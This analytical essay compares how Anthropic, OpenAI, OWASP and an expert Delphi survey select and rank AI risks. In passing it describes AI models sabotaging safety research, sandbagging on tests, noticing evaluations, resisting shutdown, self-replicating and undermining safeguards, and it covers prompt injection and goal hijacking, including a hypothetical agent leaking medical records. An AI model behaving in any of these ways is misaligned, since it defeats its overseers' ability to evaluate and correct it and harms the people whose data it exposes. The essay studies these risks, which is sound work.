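An appendix explains how Anthropic chooses threat models. The company looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging. Sometimes it roughly estimates expected damage (the size of each harm times its probability, added up over all harms), and sometimes it reasons informally. AI must also have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond that of other technologies and background conditions. The scenario must also hold up against the historical record, so Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers other factors, such as whether work on one threat would help with others.

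Anthropic's test is looser than OpenAI's because it combines damage and likelihood, so a very large harm can make up for a lower probability, as in a scoring system. Anthropic can therefore list a risk it understands poorly, such as novel weapons, which it calls an "inherently uncertain threat model." Outsiders can't easily check the result because they can't tell how much expected damage is enough, whereas with OpenAI they can ask whether a risk meets each of the five conditions.

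The comparison with history could also make new kinds of danger less likely to be listed. Biological attacks have been rare, so they are presumably listed under the exception for cases in which AI changes the pattern. OpenAI, by contrast, requires a risk to be new before listing it and, at the Critical threshold, treats novelty as a reason for its strictest safeguards.

OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, but Anthropic's four threat models don't include them. In the appendix, Anthropic mentions them as a subject of its threat intelligence research, alongside other teams' work on matters such as child safety, self-harm and jobs, but gives no specific reason for leaving them out. A cyberattack can still fall under the sabotage threat model if an AI system exploits weaknesses in the organization that uses it, but attacks by human criminals on other targets don't fit there. Two companies with similar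 products and general aims can disagree about a major danger, even though both prefer short lists of severe risks.

### Why Anthropic lists sabotage

Anthropic lists sabotage because it could make other catastrophes more likely, even if it hurts no one directly. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research, leading a company to trust a dangerous system later. Anthropic also includes models with no persistent plan to do this, such as those that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally or make innocent mistakes in high-stakes work.

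Anthropic illustrates the size of the risk with a 50% proportional increase. Suppose sabotage would raise the chance of a global catastrophe in some period from 2% to 3%. If the catastrophe would be equally bad in either case, sabotage adds half as much expected harm as there was before. On this reasoning, a risk that causes no deaths directly can come close to the top risks.

The figure of one half applies only if the sabotage happens. If the chance of sabotage were 10%, the expected increase would be a tenth of a percentage point, or one twentieth of the original risk. Anthropic discusses likelihood separately. It would consider sabotage on this scale very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything the models did, but highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. In that case, the likelihood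 would also depend on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them.

The argument is similar to OpenAI's reason for tracking self-improvement, which also causes harm through other risks. Both choices seem right if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since protecting safety research may take less work than dealing with every danger that bad research would fail to prevent. But the same argument could justify listing many other risks. Competition between AI companies, for example, might also raise the chance of many catastrophes by half, and the expert panel ranked competitive dynamics joint top with dangerous capabilities. A company that counts indirect risks therefore has to say which ones it will count. Anthropic's second reason for choosing sabotage helps a little with this, because early work on sabotage should give the company experience with problems it will need to solve for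 other priority threats.

Anthropic does not rank the four threat models, but it does rate the current level of each risk. In February it rated automated research as very low, sabotage and known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. The highest rating went to novel weapons, the threat model it called inherently uncertain. The ratings depend on the models and safeguards of the time, and Anthropic has since surpassed Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the assessment. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to the risk from its models at the end of 2026.

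### Dangers that nobody can measure yet

The strongest reason for OpenAI's "measurable" condition is that it lets people check whether a company has kept its promises. If a company says it won't release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless safeguards are in place, outsiders can ask which tests it ran and what the results were. Nobody could tell when it had broken a promise not to release a model that would "damage democracy". Without a test, the company's own staff also have no results to point to when they want to delay a profitable release.

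Even tracked categories vary in how measurable they are. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Two people could easily disagree about whether a model has reached it. One definition of the Critical threshold is more exact. AI must cut the time for a major model improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example from about 20 weeks to four, and sustain that pace for several months. But OpenAI could confirm this only after months of very fast progress, when the danger might already have arrived. OpenAI calls this definition a lagging indicator and offers an alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would give earlier warning but is harder to define.

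The weakness of this condition is that passing it depends on how well researchers can measure a risk, as well as on how dangerous the risk is. A grave risk can fail because the relevant facts are classified, as with nuclear weapons, or because nobody has paid for the experiments. The companies that would have to restrict their models are among those best able to pay. Without a further rule, a company could keep an inconvenient risk off its list by not developing a way to measure it.

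By contrast, one of Anthropic's additional factors is how hard it would be to get early warning of a threat and respond in time. The harder that is, the more Anthropic thinks prevention is appropriate. Early warning isn't quite the same as measurability, since a company might be able to test a model's ability without seeing an attack coming. Still, a danger that nobody can measure is likely to give little warning, which under Anthropic's approach is a reason to act early.

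OpenAI has five research categories, each with a potential response. For each category, it promises to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the relevant ability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes.

| Research category | What a model might do | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a severe attack through a long series of actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misaligned models if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
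| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a testing method that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gain resources | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive or sabotage the systems meant to control it | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
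| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat or develop a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI does more with its research categories than promise further research. Two of them, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, can change what OpenAI must show about a model that is already High or Critical for some other reason, which in practice now includes its leading models. But the research categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, so none of them can directly stop a release. By November 2026, 19 months after OpenAI created the five research categories, none had become a tracked category. That might reflect real difficulty in measuring them, but readers can't judge the delay against a deadline, because OpenAI gives no date by which it must either measure a danger or try something else.

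A danger can also become harder to measure after it has passed the test for listing. Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. He is also worried that the models may have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in the biological tests. If a model does this, a reassuring score is weak evidence of what it could do for an attacker. Applied literally, the "measurable" condition would then count against keeping biology on the list just when the company had most reason to worry. The cautious upper limit in the table is a better response, because it makes doubt about the biological tests a reason for stronger safeguards.

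OpenAI has begun to consider relying less on thresholds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The five conditions require someone to show that a danger is measurable before the full requirements apply to it, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that its safeguards are adequate, so gaps in the evidence weaken the developer's argument. OpenAI says it is working on a framework for these practices, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

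## Estimating likelihood from votes and recorded incidents

OpenAI's entry test leaves likelihood until later, but a ranking by expected harm needs an estimate of likelihood from the start. The usual methods are to ask people who work with AI systems and to count recorded harms. OWASP relied on a vote for its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications until August 2026, when it added a count of incidents. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but outside the top ten in the incident count.

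Neither the vote nor the incident data measures likelihood exactly. OWASP (2026) describes the list as a guide to the "most critical" security risks, and a voter could call a risk critical because it is common or because it would be disastrous. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused real harm. But much of that data comes from databases of software flaws, and some of those flaws may never have harmed anyone.

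### How OWASP made the list

For the first edition, in 2023, OWASP's volunteers wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, every edition before 2026 ranked risks by vote alone. A vote can cover a new danger before anyone has recorded a case. However, the votes are probably no more independent than the taxonomies in the MIT repository, since most voters will have seen the previous list.

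For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It then built classifiers (software that sorts text into categories), which could sort 6,639 of the records. The other 1,075, or 14%, had too little detail and did not count towards any risk.

The project gave the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Its leaders explained that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of incidents could override practitioners' judgement if incidents counted for more. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry when the two sources differed widely, but too little for imperfect data to change the whole list.

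Some of the people behind the list also sell security products. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and in September OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors from the industry. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises readers of Wilson's column about the list to keep both of his roles in mind. These ties don't show that anyone voted for commercial reasons, and security companies see many attacks that never reach a public database. But the ties are a reason to want an independent check on the vote, and the incident count is a fairly weak check because it carries only a quarter of the weight.

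### The 2026 order

The table shows the 2026 list and each risk's place in the two earlier editions, using Respan's comparison. OWASP has renamed or widened several categories between editions. For example, unbounded consumption was called "model denial of service" in 2023.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 |
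| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain (compromised models, data or software from outside) | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning (tampering with what a model learns or looks up) | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks a service) | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation (wrong output that looks credible) | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions that users should not see) | 7 | New in 2025 |
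| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system searches stored text) | 8 | New in 2025 |
| 10 | Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software unchecked) | 5 | 2 |

Eight of the ten risks changed places on the list between 2025 and 2026, but six of the ten kept the same order among themselves, and four of those six slipped one place only because other risks overtook them. Of the remaining four, excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation rose, and improper output handling fell from fifth to last. Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, wrongly lists excessive agency as the largest climber, though it rose only three.

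Improper output handling could have fallen in the ranking without becoming safer. OWASP widened the category to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Patel says it fell because everything above it became more urgent. That may be right, but the ranking alone can't confirm it, because output handling would also have fallen if it had improved while the other risks stayed the same.

The new method makes changes in rank harder to interpret. Misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh could mean that voters now worry about it more, or only that incidents now count toward the ranking. A reader would have to compare the 2025 list with the 2026 vote alone to tell which.

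The vote and the incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and also agreed on excessive agency. Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency should rank so high. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave an organization less secure. His objection is mainly to the remedy, because agents with too many permissions could be a common cause of damage even if removing permissions had drawbacks.

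OWASP's votes and incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation had the widest gap on the list, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

### How the weights decide the order

The result depends heavily on how votes and incidents are weighted. For example, suppose prompt injection gets 10 points from voters and 0 from the incident record, while misinformation gets 2 from voters and 10 from the incident record. These points are invented, and the calculation is not OWASP's formula.

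| Weight of vote and incidents | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 10 | 2 |
| 75% and 25% | 7.5 | 4 |
| 50% and 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 25% and 75% | 2.5 | 8 |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 10 |

If *w* is the weight of the vote, injection scores 10*w* and misinformation scores 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*), which is 10 − 8*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 10/18, so misinformation scores higher when the vote's weight is below about 56%. Cutting the vote's weight from 75% to 60% would not change the order, but weighting the vote and the incidents equally would put misinformation ahead of injection.

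The result also depends on how a project puts votes and incidents on the same scale. If OWASP had averaged ranks instead of points, prompt injection would probably not have come first. It ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so its weighted average rank would be at best 3.5 (three quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). If sensitive information disclosure ranked second on both, its average would be 2, and it would lead the list.

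Injection may have come first because OWASP averaged points and injection won the vote by a wide margin. With 10 points in the vote and none for incidents, injection would total 7.5, so it would lead only if sensitive information disclosure averaged below 7.5. Alternatively, OWASP may have made a special allowance for injection. The published accounts differ. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and incidents determined every place on the list, while Invicti says injection stayed on top mainly because OWASP believes good defences keep the incident count low.

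The difference matters because OWASP gave the incidents a low weight partly to allow for faults in the data. If it also made an exception for injection because its count was too low, it allowed for the same fault twice. A project that thinks a count is wrong would do better to correct it, publish the correction and then choose a weight. In the example, with equal weights, injection would regain the lead if the correction raised its incident score from 0 to above 2.

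### Why so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The idea is reasonable. A town that enforces strict wiring rules may have few electrical fires, but that would be a foolish reason to repeal the rules.

The count of fires still shows how much danger remains with the rules in place. Risk managers call this the residual risk, and they call the danger without any protection the inherent risk. A company deciding whether to keep its defences against injection needs to know the inherent risk. If it is deciding where to spend an extra dollar, the residual risk is more useful, and a low count could be a good reason to spend it elsewhere.

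The defence effect could be used to explain away any low count. Someone who thought improper output handling belonged at the top could say that teams defend against that too, and programmers have had standard ways to do so for decades. OWASP therefore needs evidence that defences explain the count for prompt injection in particular. At least three other things could produce the same number. The table gives invented figures for four situations, each resulting in ten incidents recorded as prompt injection.

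| Explanation | Attacks tried | Attacks that succeed | Successes made public | Filed as prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Under-reporting | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Misclassification | 400 | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Few attacks | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

OWASP's incident count corresponds to the last column, but distinguishing between the explanations requires data from the other three columns. Companies that run AI applications could publish how many injection attempts they detect per million requests, and researchers could set up decoy agents to see how often strangers attack them. If attempts are rare, attackers probably find older methods easier. Otherwise, the next step is to find out how many attempts succeed.

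Comparing organizations with strong and weak defences would be a stronger test of the defence effect. OWASP's argument applies to mature teams that spend heavily on the problem, but many organizations that use AI presumably have no such team, and attackers can choose their targets. If defences explain the low count, organizations with weak defences should suffer many more injections per application. If those organizations are also missing from the record, defences can't be the whole explanation, and under-reporting becomes more likely.

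Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes the simplest form of the defence effect harder to accept. If he is right, the defences keeping the count low would have to be those that limit the damage afterwards, such as restricting which files an agent can open, rather than the models themselves. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, says that limiting a fooled agent to a single record turns "a breach into a log entry". Log entries don't reach public databases, so on this account injections could be common and mostly harmless.

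Under-reporting is probably part of the explanation too. A software company usually has to announce a flaw so that customers will install the fix, but a hospital that discovers a stranger has manipulated its AI agent can change the settings and tell nobody, unless a privacy law requires it to report a leak. Victims may also never notice the manipulation. Confidential surveys and insurance claims would give some idea of how many incidents are missing from the records.

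New rules will help only partly. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The act covers products, not how customers deploy agents, so it might not apply to a hospital that gave its agent too much access.

### Evidence of misclassification

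There is better evidence for misclassification. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied GitHub security advisories, which are public notices about flaws in open-source software. They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that referred to language models or related tools. After removing those about unrelated software, they drew a random sample of 100. Two researchers read each one independently and assigned it to one or more risks on OWASP's 2025 list.

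They found a supply chain risk in 44% of the advisories, excessive agency in 20% and prompt injection in 18%. Prompt injection ranked third, but a sample of 100 is too small to separate it from excessive agency. Of the advisories, 37% had several labels. A typical combination was an injected prompt, output that the software didn't check, and an agent with the power to act on it.

The standard labels on the same advisories don't show any of this. They come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of programming errors. The most frequent label in the full set was "code injection", which means that an attacker can get a program to run the attacker's own code. One advisory with this label concerned spacy-llm, a tool for adding language models to text-processing software. The label was correct, but it didn't show that the attack worked through the templates for the model's prompts, so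 someone searching the labels for attacks on language models would miss it.

OWASP's classifiers read the records and may have caught cases like this one. They could still undercount injection if they gave each record only one label, or if the original description omitted the prompt. Someone writing a short report of the hospital leak might note only that an agent had emailed 4,000 medical records to an outsider. A classifier would reasonably file that under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency, the two risks on which the vote and the incidents agreed.

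The 18% figure from Shifat and colleagues shows that careful readers who can apply several labels find injection fairly often in at least one kind of source. It doesn't prove that OWASP's count is wrong, because they used only GitHub advisories, whereas OWASP also drew on a database of AI harms. OWASP could settle much of the question by having people relabel a few hundred of its 6,639 records, marking how each incident began separately from the damage it did. Until then, misclassification seems at least as good an explanation for OWASP's count as strong defences, since OWASP's evidence for those is mostly the judgement of practitioners.

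### The misinformation count

OWASP discounts the low number of injections because of how incidents reach the record, but it takes the high number for misinformation as a warning that voters have underestimated the problem. Reporting can distort the misinformation count too. If a lawyer submits a brief with invented cases, the opposing side and the judge have strong reasons to expose it, and the court file is public, so the incident is easier to find than most injections.

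OWASP does have an argument for taking the count seriously. It uses "misinformation" to mean a model's own errors, whereas other lists often mean propaganda, and more of the model's errors now lead directly to actions. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that files an urgent report about a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An agent with permission to change a live system could do more damage with the same mistake. Voters who still think of misinformation as a chatbot giving a wrong answer may therefore rate it too low.

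The same example shows why a risk with many recorded incidents can still rank low. An error that wastes three hours and a leak of 4,000 medical records each count as one incident. Many voters may have known that models often make mistakes but put misinformation near the bottom because they expected most of those mistakes to do little harm. In that case the vote and the count are consistent, because only the vote takes severity into account.

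### What incident records leave out

Every incident database depends on someone noticing a harm and writing it down. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions from the public and relies heavily on news reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles. Both are likely to include a case where a famous company's chatbot insults a customer. They are less likely to include a lending model that turns down slightly too many people from one district, because no applicant sees the other applicants' results. Their totals can also rise when journalists become more interested in AI.

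Vulnerability databases have a different bias because they mostly list flaws in widely used software, which helps explain why supply chain risks made up such a large share of the GitHub sample. An organization that gives its own agent too many permissions has created a risk, but these databases usually have no entry for it because there is no product to repair. The mix of sources therefore acts as a second, less visible set of weights. If OWASP had taken more of its records from the harm database and fewer from vulnerability databases, misinformation would probably have scored even higher.

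Incident counts also lag because flaws take time to find. Shifat and colleagues cite earlier research on 1,396 vulnerability reports about Python software, in which flaws often took more than three years to surface. Much of the software for AI agents is newer than that, so a low count for agents in 2026 may only mean that people haven't found the flaws yet.

Ranking risks by incident counts without usage totals can put them in the wrong order, even if every report is accurate. Suppose a database has 300 incidents involving chatbots and 30 involving agents, and organizations run ten million chatbots and 100,000 agents. Chatbots have ten times as many incidents, but agents have the higher rate, at 300 incidents per million in use compared with 30 for chatbots. Someone deciding whether to install an agent needs the rate. Incident databases rarely supply it because they collect reports of harm,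 and people don't report systems that work normally.

OWASP has handled this better in its older list for web applications. For the 2021 edition, it asked organizations how many applications they had tested and how many of those had each type of flaw, so it could calculate how common each flaw was. It chose eight of the ten categories from that data and two from a survey of practitioners, nearly the reverse of the balance in the 2026 LLM list. It kept the survey because testers need time to learn how to look for new flaws. According to Respan, the current web list draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. Companies that test AI agents for clients could pool their results in the same way and report, for example, the share of agents that an injection could take over.

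Such a rate would still count weaknesses, not attacks. Public databases record tens of thousands of new software flaws each year, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. A category can rise up a list of flaws because researchers used a new tool to look for that kind of flaw. The rise would still matter if attackers kept exploiting the same share, because the number of exploited flaws would then grow in proportion. Even that number isn't a count of attacks, because criminals can use one flaw against thousands of victims.

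Incident records contain nothing about harms that have never happened, and a short record without a disaster is very weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe had a 63% chance of happening each year, three years would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three quiet years can't rule out a yearly chance that high at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation also holds only if the chance stays constant, which is doubtful when the systems change every few months. To rank harms that have never happened, people have to rely on threat models, tests of what AI systems can do, or experts' probability estimates.

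### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP has a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition of the agent list to 9 December 2025 and describes the August 2026 LLM list as the first LLM edition built on incident evidence. The order of the agent list presumably rests on expert judgement, as in the early LLM editions. Little other evidence was available, since organizations had only recently begun to deploy agents widely.

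Goal hijacking comes first on the agent list. In this attack, someone changes an agent's goal, often by prompt injection, so the top risks on the two lists are closely related. This agreement is weak evidence for either ranking, because the two projects belong to the same community and prompt injection had already led the LLM list for two editions when the agent list came out.

OWASP separates the lists by the model's role. The LLM list applies when the model is a component of an application, and the agent list applies when it has tools, keeps memories between sessions and has effects elsewhere. Many real incidents fall on the boundary, and OWASP advises people to read both lists. This works for a security team looking for things to check, but it will cause problems if OWASP starts to weight the agent list by incidents too. The hospital leak could count as prompt injection on one list and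 goal hijacking on the other. If OWASP instead assigned every such case to the agent list, prompt injection would have even fewer incidents on the LLM list, although attackers would use it just as often.

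## Estimating severity from expert surveys

Past incidents give little idea of how bad the worst AI harms could be, so people who rank risks by severity mostly ask experts. Earlier surveys tended to ask about AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues set out to compare one AI risk with another, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository.

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In September 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries gave their first ratings. In two more rounds, in October and November, they saw charts of the group's answers and other experts' comments, with AI-written summaries. About 79% completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the comments can clear up disagreements that arise only from reading a question differently.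 Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might result by late 2030. The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown in the table.

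| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
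| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

An expert's allocation of 50 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic" would give a severity score of 3.7 (0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5) and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Each expert allocated points for both a "business as usual" scenario, in which organizations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

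### The top five

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
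| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but no risk fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralization and unemployment with inequality were each at 11%. Competitive dynamics, which tied for first by mean severity, was not one of the five. Experts may have had different policies in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short.

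The 18 figures can't be added up to get the combined chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same few events would set off most of the catastrophes, the combined chance could be close to the largest single figure, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for the combined chance, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

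### How much of the order is real

The survey does not establish the order of the top five risks. Only 0.05 points separate first from fifth, and an expert who moved five percentage points from "severe" to "catastrophic" would raise a risk's score by that much. Between 68 and 120 experts said they knew about each of these risks, so a different sample of similar experts could easily have produced a different order. The confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, and all five include 17% and 18%.

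Risks with overlapping intervals may still differ. The estimated chance of catastrophe differs by 8.7 percentage points between dangerous capabilities and false information. This is roughly 2.6 standard errors, calculated from their intervals and treating the two groups of raters as independent. That is some evidence of a real difference, but it is weaker than it looks because this is the widest of the ten gaps between pairs of the five risks.

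Two risks can have nearly the same mean severity but very different chances of catastrophe, because the mean treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose experts give Risk A a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 40% chance of severe harm. They give Risk B a 20% chance of minor harm, 40% of substantial harm, 20% of severe harm and 20% of catastrophic harm. Both risks have a mean severity of 3.4. If substantial harm means 10 deaths, severe harm 10,000 and catastrophic harm 2 million, the expected toll is about 4,000 deaths for A and 402,000 for B.

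Experts in the study estimated about a 17% chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue their own goals under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information. Yet AI systems that pursue their own goals are not in the top five risks by mean severity. A reader who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should therefore sort risks by the chance of catastrophe rather than by the mean.

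Averages can also hide disagreement. If a fifth of the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and the rest put it at 5%, the average is 20%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe, especially for dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI systems with their own goals. The study formally tested for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility, but not on severity.

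### Severity and concern

All the experts also saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

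Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field especially vivid, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation seems plausible here because the study defines overreliance to include emotional dependence and weaker social ties, while none of the scale's ten kinds of harm is psychological or social in that sense. If someone becomes dependent on a chatbot and stops seeing friends, the harm is hard to classify under categories such as property damage, privacy breaches and voter suppression.

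Rating the risk to AI welfare posed a similar problem because the scale included no harms to AI systems. Experts had to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn against taking its low score to mean that experts thought it unimportant.

### Objections to the panel's figures

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be unusually concerned, but argue that general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

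There is good reason to ask specialists, but doing so doesn't correct for bias in who volunteered. If the whole panel is too worried by about the same amount, the percentages are too high, but the ranking of risks may still be right. A bigger problem for the ranking is that different people rated different risks. If weapons specialists are more pessimistic than misinformation specialists, weapons will rank higher even if the dangers are equal. Having some experts also rate risks outside their own field would show how large this effect is.

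Another objection is that the scale equates different kinds of harm. It puts $100 billion in losses at the same level as a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 per death. Governments of rich countries typically use values in the millions when they decide how much to spend on saving a life. The scale also puts permanent worldwide authoritarian rule at that level, though Saeri and colleagues concede that this might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They adapted the best existing scales they could find and tested the result on six experts. Those experts thought the original financial threshold for a catastrophe, $10 billion, was too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

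The word "catastrophe" can therefore mislead readers, who may picture a million deaths when some experts may have been thinking of financial losses. Fraud that cost $20 billion a year would meet the financial threshold in five years if an expert added up the annual losses. The published figures don't separate the chance of mass death from the chance of large financial losses, but a future survey could ask about each.

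Two of the top three risks, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", also overlap. Saeri and colleagues limit the second category to people deliberately using AI as a weapon, but they acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in both. They argue that narrower categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

Forecasting tournaments pose the most serious challenge to the panel's estimates. Their participants have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, and the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about 60 times the top of that range. Saeri and colleagues reply that the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. They say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, and cite a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths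 or $200 billion in losses. But they also acknowledge research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

The different definitions could explain much of the gap, since an event can meet the panel's definition without killing anyone. No one knows how much they explain, but researchers could find out by asking the same people both questions. Until then, the panel's percentages are better for comparing risks within the study than for estimating how likely a disaster is. They are also a year old, since the panel finished in November 2025, nine months before OpenAI decided that one of its models might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

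### What counts as a catastrophe

Most lists of severe AI risks set a minimum level of harm, and the levels differ widely. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The table shows the law's definition, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with four others.

| List | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|
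| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Over 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| The expert panel | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |
| Anthropic's choice of threat models | No number | No number |

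OpenAI appears twice because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a higher bar than its legal-compliance framework. OpenAI set the higher bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A risk of 100 deaths can therefore count as severe for legal compliance but fall far below the level in the safety policy. When OpenAI (2026) published the compliance framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

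The numbers are only part of California's test. The harm must also come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Even a very damaging cyberattack doesn't appear to qualify if a criminal directs the model at every step.

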